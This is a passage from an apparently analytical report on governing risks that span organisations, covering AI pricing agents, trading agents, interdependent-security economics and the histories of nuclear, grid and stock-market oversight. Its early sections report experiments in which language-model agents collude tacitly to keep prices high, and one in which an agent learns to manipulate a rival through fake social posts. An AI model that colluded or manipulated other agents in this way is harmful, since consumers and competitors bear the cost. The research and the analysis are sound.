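Fish and colleagues reported in 2025 that agents based on language models collude in this way. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes their experiment, in which each firm had its own GPT-4 agent for 300 rounds. In each round, the agents set their prices, then saw every firm's prices and their own sales and profits. They could also leave themselves notes for the next round.

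In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such collusion would survive in a less tidy market. They mostly used agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied one factor at a time.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
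| Two patient agents, one running a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between competitors usually weakened collusion, but when a large model faced a smaller one, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. A regulator that treated the use of different models as evidence of healthy competition could therefore be mistaken. The figure for three sellers also suggests that adding one more competitor may not solve the problem, although agents never sustained collusion with five sellers.

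A newer model does not necessarily start from competitive prices either. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tried a similar two-seller market with GPT-6-Luna to study whether collusion lasts. He could not use it as a test because fresh agents did not price competitively, so there was no competitive behaviour for agents to return to.

All of these agents had separate and competing goals, though in each experiment one research team ran both sides. The danger differs from that in the insurance claim because either seller could end the collusion alone by cutting its price. But it has no reason to, because its own accounts show high profits.

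Some evidence comes from real markets, where the software was not necessarily a language model. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which pricing algorithms increased profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. They also discuss the US Justice Department's case over RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. The case targeted the sharing of information through that software. A landlord could see its own recommendation, but RealPage was in a position to see the interaction across its customers, and it had a commercial interest in continuing it.

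### Do agents follow one another?

A crowd of traders makes prices more accurate if their mistakes cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examine what happens when they don't. Suppose each of *N* agents deviates from the trade that would correct the price, with variance *σ*², and the average correlation between any two agents' deviations is *ρ*. The variance of their average deviation is

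(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The first part shrinks as more agents join. The second part stays the same however many there are.

The researchers estimated both from the responses of seven models to 64 trading situations. A single model's variance was about 0.021, of which about 0.010 would remain however many agents were added. An unlimited number of such agents would therefore be only about as steady as two independent ones. More capable models deviated in more similar ways, whether or not the same company had made them. This fits the earlier evidence on correlated errors, but seven models are a small sample, and the 21 pairs they compared overlap heavily.

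The researchers then simulated a market. When agents had accurate information about an asset's value, replacing more of the traders who bought and sold at random with agents brought prices closer to that value. The researchers then gave every agent the same commentary, falsely claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high and instructing the agents to trade on a lower one. In a market made up entirely of AI agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of the random traders. One model traded in the wrong direction more often than in the right one.

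This is a severe test because the false reports all agreed, reached every agent and included an instruction. All the AI agents in each simulated market also used the same model. The result is better evidence of what happens when agents share a false source than of how a typical market will behave.

It is also a common-cause failure, because all the agents act on the same bad input. In herding, agents copy one another, so one agent's mistake can cause the next. The evidence that AI agents herd is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimistic beliefs spread and produced bubbles. But in experiments by the US Federal Reserve, agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. Agents that seldom copy one another can still act alike if they all have the same information,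 so the Federal Reserve's result does not rule out the failure that Ross and colleagues simulated.

An agent can also learn to manipulate what other agents read. In another simulation in the survey, a trading program that controlled posts on a social feed learned to mislead a rival that traded on public mood, and its own profit rose by about 50%. *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls flash crashes and sudden joint sell-offs among AI agents "mechanistically plausible". The flash crash of 2010 is a real example of automated trading going wrong, but it did not involve agents of this kind.

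### Seventeen risks of interacting AI

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin, lists 17 such risks in seven categories. Some come from published experiments and others from two imagined scenarios, one about an electricity grid full of AI agents and the other about welfare services. The table sorts these risks by the evidence the paper cites and the experiments described above.

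| Category | Observed among artificial agents in experiments | Mainly reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Inadequate communication, observation sensitivity | Uncontrollable communication |
| Start-up | None | Initial signal propagation |
| Limit, meaning a bad state in which a system settles | Herding behaviour, with mixed results | Collective quality deterioration, strong coupling, strategic misalignment |
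| Exit | None | Emergent distrust |
| Coalition-building | Echo chambers, power imbalance, tacit collusion | None |
| Resource management | Mismanagement of shared resources | Discriminatory resource allocation |
| Complexification, meaning simple risks that combine | Lack of system-level safety | Unpredictable evolution, chaotic negative behaviour |

In a simulation where agents had to share a resource without exhausting it, the best of 15 models, all now old, succeeded less than 54% of the time. In a game where copies of one model had to settle on a name for something, a large enough minority using a different name could convert the whole population. This result is the basis for "power imbalance", since a few coordinated agents might steer many others.

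Darius and colleagues use "strong coupling" for agents that are too similar and too ready to rely on one another, regardless of how much time or spare capacity the system has. This differs from Perrow's tight coupling, which refers to a lack of time and spare capacity. Darius and colleagues infer the risk of strong coupling from research on how social norms spread.

The welfare scenario is hypothetical but plausible. One agency's agent labels a citizen "high-risk", perhaps wrongly. Other agencies' agents receive the label and treat the citizen with more suspicion, which produces further records that seem to confirm it. The researchers base this on real scandals, including Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch SyRI system. Those scandals are evidence that automated decisions can hurt many people, but not that agents will pass a label around in this way.

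The list is more useful for helping system designers think of risks than for judging which risks are likely. It gives no probabilities, and its entries overlap. For instance, "lack of system-level safety" covers any harm that individually safe agents cause together, which could describe several of the other risks.

### How often do organisations' agents meet?

In mid-2026, AI agents of different organisations rarely interacted, at least by design. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and AI start-ups, and found that many organisations had several agents but few were deliberately connecting them. The main exception was programming, where a coding agent may start others to work on parts of a task. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation intentionally link different agents across several of its own business functions, let alone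 link them to another company's agents.

Agents that dealt with customers usually had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering questions from a handbook. When one agent passed a customer to another, it generally handed over the entire original request, and often only one agent was active at a time. Misunderstandings like the one in the insurance example are therefore unlikely. These restrictions also suggest that companies are accepting less flexible agents in return for more control.

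The consultations covered a selection of companies in a fast-moving market, so they cannot provide a rate, and later research doesn't provide one either. The November 2026 survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. This is only weak evidence that such coordination is rare, because a firm's own records would not normally capture it.

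Consumers may connect agents to companies before companies connect agents to each other, because a person can install a general-purpose agent without a compliance department's permission. Reid and colleagues report that such agents are starting to appear as customers of companies' services. A company could therefore become part of a multi-agent system without having decided to build one.

Pricing agents can interact even if the organisations using them have never linked their software. According to Keppo and colleagues, Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. If a rival did the same and each system took the other's published fares as an input, the two systems would be interacting.

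## Can one organisation govern a risk that arises between organisations?

If two airlines' pricing systems read each other's fares, each airline can switch off its own system, but neither can inspect the other's or order it to change. It seems to follow that neither can govern what the two systems do together. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. The risk depends on the joint state of several organisations.
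2. Each organisation sees only its own part of the system.
3. Each can change only its own part.
4. Each bears only part of the loss, so it spends too little on prevention.

All four are roughly true of the Überlingen collision, but each has exceptions, and one organisation can sometimes remove a risk that depends on several.

### Does a joint risk need a joint remedy?

Suppose three firms each have a faulty setting on 10% of days, independently. If an accident happens only when all three settings are faulty at once, it happens on 0.1% of days, and any one firm can prevent it by always keeping its own setting right. If one faulty setting is enough, the accident happens on about 27% of days, and a firm that always keeps its own setting right only reduces this to 19%.

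In the Virginia incident of 2024, changing either the utility's settings or the data centres' would probably have kept most of the demand on the grid. By contrast, an airline that checks its own bags for bombs is still at risk if it accepts bags transferred from any airline that does not.

Mismatched conventions are harder for one organisation to fix alone. When the garage and the insurer both subtracted the excess, either could have solved the problem by adopting the other's convention, but it would have needed to know what that convention was. A company that changes its own practice without asking may break an arrangement that used to work.

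### Where does an organisation's part end?

Companies see very little of one another's systems. Reid and colleagues explain that each company's logs, identity records and monitoring tools stop at its own boundary, and that investigators cannot easily combine them unless the companies have arranged this in advance. A company also cannot put another firm's AI agents in its own test laboratory, though it can build imitations and test against those.

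Mistakes are also harder to undo when they involve more than one organisation. In one of Reid and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit in its own system to the $10,000 it had intended. The agent checked the limit only once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Within a single company, somebody could cancel the order, but here another company has a binding agreement, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

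An organisation can usually control what it accepts from others. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) names El Al as the one airline that screened bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988 started its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed aircraft at Frankfurt or London. Pan Am could not run security in Malta, but it would have had a chance to find the bomb if it had screened transferred bags as El Al did.

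The premises about what a firm can see and change are therefore too strong. A firm can inspect, delay or refuse whatever arrives without knowing how it became dangerous. These powers help much less when nothing is wrong with what arrives. For example, an insurer's agent that inspected the garage's €2,500 claim would have found a genuine repair, a valid policy and a plausible amount.

### Why might each firm spend too little?

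Kunreuther and Heal built a model of airline baggage that also fits many other losses that start at one firm and spread to another. Two identical firms each decide whether to pay for protection. Protection stops losses that start at the firm itself but not losses that arrive from its neighbour. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy:

- the loss, *L*, is 1,000;
- an unprotected firm causes itself that loss with probability *p* = 0.1;
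- an unprotected neighbour passes on that loss with probability *q* = 0.2;
- protection costs *c* = 90.

A firm can suffer the loss only once, just as a second bomb cannot destroy the same aircraft again. The table gives each firm's expected cost.

| | Firm B protects itself | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A protects itself** | A 90, B 90 | A 290, B 100 |
| **Firm A does not** | A 100, B 290 | A 280, B 280 |

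If B protects itself, A can pay 90 for protection or accept an expected loss of *pL* = 100, so A protects itself too. If B does not protect itself, A's expected cost is 290 with protection (the 90 it pays plus an expected loss of *qL* = 200 from B) and *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* = 280 without it, so A does nothing. B's lack of protection reduces the value of A's protection from 100 to *p*(1 − *q*)*L* = 80, because B would have caused the loss anyway in one case out of five.

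The firms therefore have two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither can do better by changing its choice alone. Either both protect themselves, at a joint cost of 180, or neither does, at a joint cost of 560. The kind of problem the firms face depends on what protection costs.

| Cost of protection | What each firm does |
|---|---|
| Below 80 | Protects itself whatever its neighbour does |
| 80 to 100 | Protects itself only if it expects its neighbour to |
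| 100 to 280 | Does nothing, although both would be better off if both paid |
| Above 280 | Does nothing, which is also the cheapest outcome for the pair |

If protection costs 90, the main obstacle is that each firm doubts the other will protect itself. A fine or subsidy of slightly more than 10 would make protection worthwhile even for a firm that expected its neighbour to do nothing. If protection costs 150, more confidence would not help, because a firm saves money by staying unprotected whatever its neighbour does. The firms then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each makes the sensible choice for itself and both end up worse off than if both had protected themselves.

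The premise about losses is clearest when we look at who benefits from protection. If A protects itself while B is unprotected, A pays 90, and the protection saves A 80 and B 180. Kunreuther and Heal cite a real example from research on LoJack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it deters car theft in general, and the owners who pay for it receive less than 10% of the total benefit.

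The number of firms matters a great deal for some losses. A bomb can destroy only one aircraft, so in the baggage model additional airlines do not make the problem worse, but a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. If *p* and *q* are both 0.1, protection against a virus is worth 90 to a firm with one unprotected neighbour, about 39 to a firm with nine, and less than 1 to a firm with forty-nine. On a large enough network of unprotected firms, hardly any precaution is worth its cost to the firm that takes it.

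Underinvestment can also arise for the opposite reason. If everyone around you has had a vaccine, you have less reason to get it yourself, because you are unlikely to catch the disease. Announcing that most others have protected themselves would therefore discourage an undecided patient, even though it would encourage an undecided airline. Some firms also profit from the interaction. Sellers whose pricing agents collude are not underestimating a loss of their own, because their customers bear it.

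The premise about spending is often true, but it does not make underinvestment inevitable. The model assumes identical firms that know all the probabilities and choose once. Kunreuther and Heal left the question of what leads real organisations to invest in security to later research. Their model explains why firms might spend too little, but it is much weaker evidence about how much they spend.

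### Who has to move first?

In *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, Kearns and Ortiz applied the model to 122 airlines. They used 35,362 reservations from August 2002 to estimate how often passengers, and so presumably their bags, changed from one airline to another. They had no data on costs and risks, so they assumed that each airline had a 1% direct risk and that an explosion would cost about 110 times as much as full protection.

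In their simulation, the smallest airlines quickly settled on full protection, while the thirteen or so largest settled on no protection. The large airlines received so many bags from other airlines that checking their own bags would have made them only slightly safer. This is discouraging because large airlines also pass bags to many others, so their precautions would do the most to protect other airlines.

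The large firms' influence can also benefit everyone. Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, prove that if each firm's protection makes protection more worthwhile for the others, and if all firms protecting themselves and none doing so are both stable outcomes, then some group of firms can, by protecting themselves, tip all the rest into doing the same. Under further assumptions, including that any given firm affects all the others equally, the smallest such group consists of the firms with the largest effects. In related work, they show that the smallest group is also the cheapest to persuade.

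Suppose one large firm deals with nine small ones. As before, each firm has a direct risk of 0.1, the loss is 1,000 and protection costs 90. An unprotected large firm passes the loss to each small firm with probability 0.1. An unprotected small firm passes it to the large firm with probability 0.03 and to each of the other small firms with probability 0.01.

| | Value of protection if nobody else has it | If only the large firm has it | If everyone else has it |
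|---|---|---|---|
| **Large firm** | 76 | | 100 |
| **Each small firm** | 83 | 92 | 100 |

No firm buys protection first, because it costs 90. But if somebody covers the large firm's shortfall of 14, the small firms will follow, and from then on the large firm's protection pays for itself. A single organisation with a little money could therefore improve the security of all ten. This would not work if protection cost 95, because the small firms would not follow the large one, even though all ten would still gain if everyone paid.

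### Three tiers of shared control

Reid and colleagues sort systems of AI agents into three tiers, according to how much common governance applies to any two agents that interact.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Who can act | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Singular governance** | One organisation, for every agent | That organisation | Nothing in principle, though it may not understand what its agents do together |
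| **Federated governance** | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform that they all join | Each organisation for its own agents, and the group or platform for what passes between them | The inner workings of other organisations' agents |
| **Open environments** | Nobody for the whole system | Each organisation for its own agents, and volunteers who build shared standards | Agents whose owners do not take part |

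A company can move down this table without deciding to. It may build a customer service system for people and believe that it controls every agent involved. If a customer then sends an agent to ask for a refund, someone else controls part of the interaction, even though the company's own software has not changed.

The argument from limited reach applies best to the open tier. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners. An owner who can register thousands of agents can make them vouch for one another, so a long list of recommendations may come from one owner.

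Let's Encrypt, a free and automated issuer of digital certificates, largely solved the problem of giving websites a cheap way to prove their identity, but agents have no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues hope that such services will come from polycentric governance, in which several independent bodies have overlapping roles and none has central authority. They acknowledge that most of this infrastructure is immature. If a failure spreads through shared registries and marketplaces, they write, "no single operator can halt the cascade alone". It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that tried to halt everything and interrupted other people's business.

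The tiers describe who has authority, not how well they use it. The AWS outage of 2025 lasted about 14 hours even though one company controlled all the failing parts. The tiers also make the middle case look more equal than it often is, because a platform that writes the rules for everyone can have far more reach than any of its members.

### Hubs that can see and stop most of the system

Amazon's marketplace has such a hub. For each product, an algorithm picks one seller for the Buy Box, the offer with the "Add to Cart" button. Shakhgildyan (2026) notes that most sales go through this box, so the other sellers are effectively invisible to most shoppers. Amazon can also withhold the box, and its seller agreement lets it suspend or terminate accounts that it associates with deceptive, illegal or high-risk activity.

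A hub also sees more than its members do. For *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon*, Gleason, Zhang and Wilson (2026) recorded 17,754 products every hour for eight weeks, along with offers from 59,301 competitors. Amazon presumably had most of this information already. If the sellers' pricing agents began to raise prices in step, each seller would see only that its own business was good, but Amazon could notice the pattern across all of them and take away their sales within minutes by withholding the Buy Box.

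This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody can see or change the whole system. But it depends on the hub wanting to protect the system, and Amazon also competes with the sellers it ranks. Its power over them can stop one pricing problem and create another. Fortune reports that Amazon has withheld the Buy Box to protect customers from price-gouging, but also to press sellers into matching lower prices on other websites. The second practice is central to the US Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against the company.

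A hub that acts quickly will also make mistakes. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 10,000 sellers are dangerous, and an automated check catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would suspend 9 dangerous sellers and about 100 harmless ones. A wrongful suspension harms the seller. According to KEYT, a local news site, even a seller who answers a compliance request immediately may be offline for two or three days.

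People may also learn to trigger the safeguard on purpose. The trade publication PPC Land describes a seller who blamed a blocked account on sabotage by a competitor, and a practitioner who argues that anyone who knows the right wording can steer Amazon's automated moderation. One complaint isn't enough to show how common this is, but a rival clearly has a motive to try.

Hubs outside online retail have limits too. They tend to see and control only what happens within their own business, while a failure may spread to the next market or network. In the flash crash, CME Group's computers could pause trading in E-mini futures but not in the shares that kept falling elsewhere. In the second and larger Virginia incident, on 22 July 2026, PJM could cut generation but had no rules in force that required data centres to stay connected.

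### Terms that a buyer can impose

An organisation can use a contract to influence how another organisation manages risk. If protection costs 150, the two firms in Kunreuther and Heal's model would each gain by signing an agreement to protect themselves, because each would pay 150 instead of 280. But after signing, either firm could save another 50 by secretly dropping its protection while the other kept its promise. The contract therefore has to provide for inspection and a penalty of more than 50.

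If every pair of firms needs its own contract, ten firms need 45 contracts and a hundred need 4,950. A large buyer can avoid much of this by imposing the same terms on every supplier. Reid and colleagues suggest that such terms could define shared vocabulary, require joint tests and incident reports, and allow a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. Kunreuther and Heal propose a blunter method, in which airlines that screen bags refuse passengers and luggage from airlines that don't. This works only if losing the refusing airlines' business would hurt the others.

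An insurer that covers both firms has similar leverage. If each firm has its own insurer, A's insurer considers only A's losses. While B remains unprotected, it will reduce A's premium by at most 80, which is less than the 90 that protection costs. A single insurer for both could require each firm to protect itself and reduce each premium by 100. But an insurer that cannot check what its customers do may make them more careless, because they know the insurer will pay.

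Contracts also fail when the parties misunderstand each other. In Reid and colleagues' example, a buyer's agent sends a supplier's agent a form that says "coffee", "18" and "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July. A contract that requires both companies to use the same form can still leave them with different orders unless it also defines the units and the date format.

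A large buyer can also spread a problem by making every supplier use the same software or form, which creates the conditions for a common-cause failure. Its terms may not reach the suppliers' own suppliers, and its contractual rights are useful only if it exercises them. The FAA, for example, had a contract with L3Harris but had not closely supervised its work.

### Mergers

When a firm buys its neighbour, the neighbour's losses become its own. In the model, protecting both sites costs a merged firm 180 and protecting neither costs it 560, so it would pay up to 280 per site for protection. Without a contract, two separate firms would never pay more than 100 each. The merged firm can also read both sets of records, test both systems together and order changes to either.

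A single company may still fail to govern such a risk. Kunreuther and Heal point out that its divisions can face the same problem as separate firms. One trader in Singapore destroyed the British bank Barings, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed largely because of what its Houston office had done. A division gains less from being careful if another division can bankrupt the company anyway. Someone at head office has to notice the risk and pay for precautions that no division would choose alone. In a fast-moving failure, the company also faces the difficulty Perrow described of combining central command with local discretion.

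Mergers can also remove slack. Suppose two firms each have an outage on 1% of days, independently of each other. Customers who can use either firm will find both down on 0.01% of days. If the firms merge and move everything onto one equally reliable system to save money, those customers will have no service on 1% of days, a hundred times as often. The merged firm may have fewer misunderstandings between its parts, but it may also do more damage when it fails.

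Mergers also have a practical limit. A buyer could perhaps have brought L3Harris and one of its equipment suppliers under the same ownership, but nobody would merge the FAA, the airlines, Cisco and HPE to make their routers work together. However much a company takes over, it will still have outside suppliers and customers.

### What a firm can do alone

Any firm can reduce its own exposure without asking permission. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies whose agents deal with unknown parties give them few tools, cap their spending and the rate at which they act, treat incoming messages as possibly hostile, and require a person to approve large commitments. An agent that can only choose from a list of standard answers cannot sign a ruinous contract, whatever another agent tells it. But it also cannot do most of the things that make agents useful, so the company gives up flexibility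 for safety.

Protection against careless neighbours may also be expensive. Suppose an airline in the model could follow El Al's example and screen every incoming bag for an extra 60. It would pay 150 in total, far less than an expected loss of 280. But if both airlines did this, they would spend 300 between them, when they could get the same safety for 180 by checking each bag once, at the start, and trusting each other.

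A precaution can also move the danger to someone else. If a burglar picks one of ten houses at random, a visible alarm on one house raises the risk for each of the others from 10% to about 11%. In much the same way, the Virginia data centres moved the problem to the grid when they switched to backup power. A trader who leaves a falling market leaves one fewer possible buyer for everyone still trying to sell.

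A company can take some precautions on its own that protect connected companies as well as itself, such as releasing updates in stages or limiting how often its software retries a request. Firms probably take such precautions less often than they should, because part of the benefit goes to others, but they do not need anyone else's consent to do so.

### Preventing, containing and keeping working

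The argument from limited reach is strongest for **prevention**, provided that any one of many organisations can start the failure. One firm's care then does not stop the others from starting it, and a firm that wants to stop them has to pay, persuade, buy or exclude them. If the failure needs a contribution from a particular organisation, that organisation can prevent it alone by withholding the contribution. The main obstacle is then not knowing how the other organisations' systems behave, as in Virginia in 2024.

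**Containment** requires control over the path the failure spreads along, but much less knowledge of its causes. A hub can contain a failure if every important path runs through it, as the FAA did when it halted departures before anyone understood the fault in the network. A firm that isn't a hub can disconnect itself, but this protects the rest of the system only if the failure would have spread through that firm. When several markets or platforms offer other paths, they have to agree beforehand on who may stop what, because they are unlikely to negotiate it in the few seconds or minutes a fast failure allows.

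**Keeping working** is the task an organisation can most often manage alone, but only for its own service. A hospital can keep paper forms and train its staff to use them when the computers fail, whoever caused the failure. It cannot keep other hospitals open, and its plan may depend on the same spare generators or second cloud company as theirs. Ten hospitals could each sensibly plan to hire the only spare generator in the region. Somebody would have to compare all ten plans to discover the conflict, and no single hospital has the authority to demand them.

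## How have other industries governed risks shared between organisations?

A hospital cannot demand its neighbours' emergency plans, but American nuclear companies have sent inspectors into one another's plants since 1980. Power companies, stock exchanges and airlines have also given somebody the right to examine what happens at more than one company. All four arrangements grew out of failures that alarmed a whole industry, and none of those failures involved AI.

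| | What prompted it | Who looks across organisations | Who can stop what | What rule-breakers face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear power** | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Inspectors from a body that the companies fund | Each company can shut its own plant, and the federal regulator can shut any plant | Low grades, pressure from other companies, dearer insurance |
| **Electricity** | The blackout of August 2003 | Regional coordinators | Coordinators can order companies to reroute power or disconnect customers | Fines |
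| **Stock markets** | The flash crash of 2010 | Data systems that the exchanges share | Automatic rules halt one share or the whole market | Action by the exchanges and the federal regulator |
| **Aviation** | A series of crashes and near misses | A confidential reporting service and accident investigators | Each country can ground aircraft and close its airspace | Fines, lost licences, exclusion from other countries |

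### Nuclear companies that inspect one another

American utilities ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978 and cancelled 97, according to *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015). After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they had reason to fear that another accident at any plant would end the whole industry. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament and judged the self-regulation that followed a surprising success.

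According to Ellis, who used to run INPO, its inspection teams include experienced people on loan from other companies. They give each plant a numerical grade and brief the company's chief executive bluntly. The chief executives also meet once a year, with 100% attendance according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The reports stay confidential, which encourages frankness but keeps the public from checking them.

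Operators also face financial pressure. A plant's grade affects what it pays for insurance, and since 1975 federal law has required every reactor operator to pay a "retrospective premium" if an accident at any American plant does more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. The commentator Jack Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, operators have to join INPO in practice, even though membership is formally voluntary.

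The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own oversight body, cannot close a plant. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. After the shutdown it took its complaints to the company's directors, and the top executives soon left. Pressure from other companies seems to have worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant.

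By Ellis's figures, American plants raised their output from 63% to 92% of what was possible, and automatic shutdowns at a typical plant fell from about seven a year to none. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and specialist firms bought many of the plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance.

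INPO's inspectors can also miss serious damage. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. Only a thin inner lining still held back the coolant. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had noticed the damage.

### From voluntary to mandatory rules on the grid

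Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, was also at the centre of the worst blackout in North American history. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, some for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* puts the cost to the United States at $4–10 billion.

At 3:05 that afternoon, the grid could still have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 components. Over the next hour, three of FirstEnergy's major lines failed one after another because the company had let trees grow too close to them. This was a common-cause failure, and it turned into a cascade as the remaining lines took on the load. People had an hour to prevent that, but no organisation had both the information and the authority to act:

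- **FirstEnergy** could have disconnected customers to relieve its lines. Its alarm system had failed, and its staff did not know that they were in trouble.
- **MISO**, the regional coordinator responsible for FirstEnergy's part of Ohio, lacked live data on an important line and was slow to see the problem. FirstEnergy had also not signed the agreement that would have given MISO full authority over it.
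- **PJM**, the coordinator next door, had no joint procedure with MISO for a danger that one of them noticed in the other's area.
- **NERC**, which then had "Council" in its name, wrote the industry's reliability rules but could not punish anyone for ignoring them.

The investigators estimated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron would have prevented the blackout. That was about 22% of the area's demand and 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. They thought MISO should have given orders even without a signed agreement. They also recommended legal protection against lawsuits and retaliation for operators who disconnect customers, since few people will cut power to part of a city to prevent a larger blackout that may not happen.

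Investigators of the August 2003 blackout counted seven violations of NERC's voluntary standards. NERC's members voted on those standards, and many were vague enough for a company to interpret them to fit its existing practices. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S.-Canada Task Force Presents Final Report on Blackout of August 2003* (2004) calls the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts, so the industry had known what to fix and had not done enough about it.

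The most important of the 46 recommendations was to make the standards compulsory. Congress did so in August 2005. The federal energy regulator, FERC, approved the first 83 mandatory standards in March 2007. Violations became punishable on 18 June, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*. ElectricNet's *Mandatory Reliability Standards Enforceable For First Time Starting June 18* (2007) gives the maximum fine as $1 million a day.

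Fines did not prevent every large blackout. In September 2011, a failure at one site in Arizona cascaded through Southern California and northern Mexico in 11 minutes and left 2.7 million customers without power. FERC and NERC again found that operators had not been able to see enough of their neighbours' systems. But NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports that transmission outages are becoming shorter and less severe. Operators only once deliberately cut off customers to protect the grid in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *NERC report says BESS in ERCOT can improve primary frequency response*. NERC is partly assessing its own work, but it would have difficulty hiding power cuts.

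### How a control room held California together

California contrasts with Ohio. In the late 1990s the state broke up its electricity industry. Private firms bought many of the power stations, the old utilities kept the lines, and a new independent operator directed the grid. In 2000 and 2001 prices rose sharply and supplies ran short. The research on aircraft carriers and reactors had traced reliability to a single organisation with steady conditions and a clear hierarchy, so one would have expected blackouts in California.

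California's lights mostly stayed on during the 2001 electricity crisis. *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures* (Schulman, Roe and colleagues, 2004) reports rolling blackouts on six days that year, totalling less than an hour per household. The researchers watched the grid operator's control-room staff at work and found that they changed their approach according to how volatile conditions were and how many ways they had to balance supply and demand.

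| | Many options | Few options |
|---|---|---|
| **Calm conditions** | "Just in case": hold plenty in reserve | "Just this way": declare an emergency and have everyone follow set instructions |
| **Volatile conditions** | "Just in time": put a solution together at the last moment | "Just for now": use whatever quick fix remains |

The most dangerous of these is "just for now", because each quick fix may use up an option that the staff will need an hour later. The staff could escape it by declaring an emergency and ordering utilities to cut off some customers, which made conditions calmer but had known drawbacks. One of the researchers, Mark de Bruijne, found much the same reliance on improvisation in a Dutch mobile phone network. He used the term "networked reliability" for the reliability that several firms produce together in real time.

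The California study is limited evidence that skilled control-room staff can replace a single owner. California's staff had a live picture of the whole grid and the authority to cut demand, while MISO had neither for FirstEnergy's lines in 2003. The study also covers only one grid operator during one crisis. "Reliable" here means only that the lights stayed on; the crisis still cost Californians billions of dollars and bankrupted the state's largest utility.

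### Halts on the stock market

After the flash crash, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual shares and funds, and made the existing market-wide ones easier to trigger. The breakers for individual securities set a band around the recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security stops for five minutes. Under the market-wide rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index since the previous day's close halts trading in all American shares for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% does so again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Exchanges had used market-wide halts since 1988, but from 1998 the first halt required a 10% fall, so the fall of about 9% on the day of the flash crash did not trigger it.

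#### 24 August 2015

The new rules had their first big test one Monday morning, when fear about China's economy drove share prices down. According to a summary by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8% within five minutes of the opening. The shares in the index were worth about 8% less than on Friday, but the published index never fell by more than 5.2%, so the market-wide halt did not begin.

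The reason was a mismatch between two sensible practices. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened many shares by hand on volatile days, which took time. The company that calculates the index took each share's price from its home exchange, so it used Friday's price for any share that had not yet opened there. If half the index by value has dropped 8% and the other half is still at Friday's prices, the index shows a fall of 4%.

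The halts on individual securities did take effect, perhaps too often. The Star's *NYSE calls for coordination among exchanges to ease volatility* (2016) reports 1,278 of them, compared with 39 on a typical day. Some may have shifted the disruption rather than ending it. SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Two stayed close to the price of the index's futures. Trading in the third stopped twice, and between the halts the difference between its buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times its usual size.

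Options on funds that had been through a halt also went longer without firm prices, even when the analysts excluded the halts themselves. The halts may have caused this, because a trader who cannot buy or sell a fund cannot easily hedge an option on it. But the funds in most trouble were also the most likely to reach their limits, and the analysts call their work exploratory. The Star reports that the NYSE afterwards asked all exchanges to coordinate their rules on halts.

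#### March 2020

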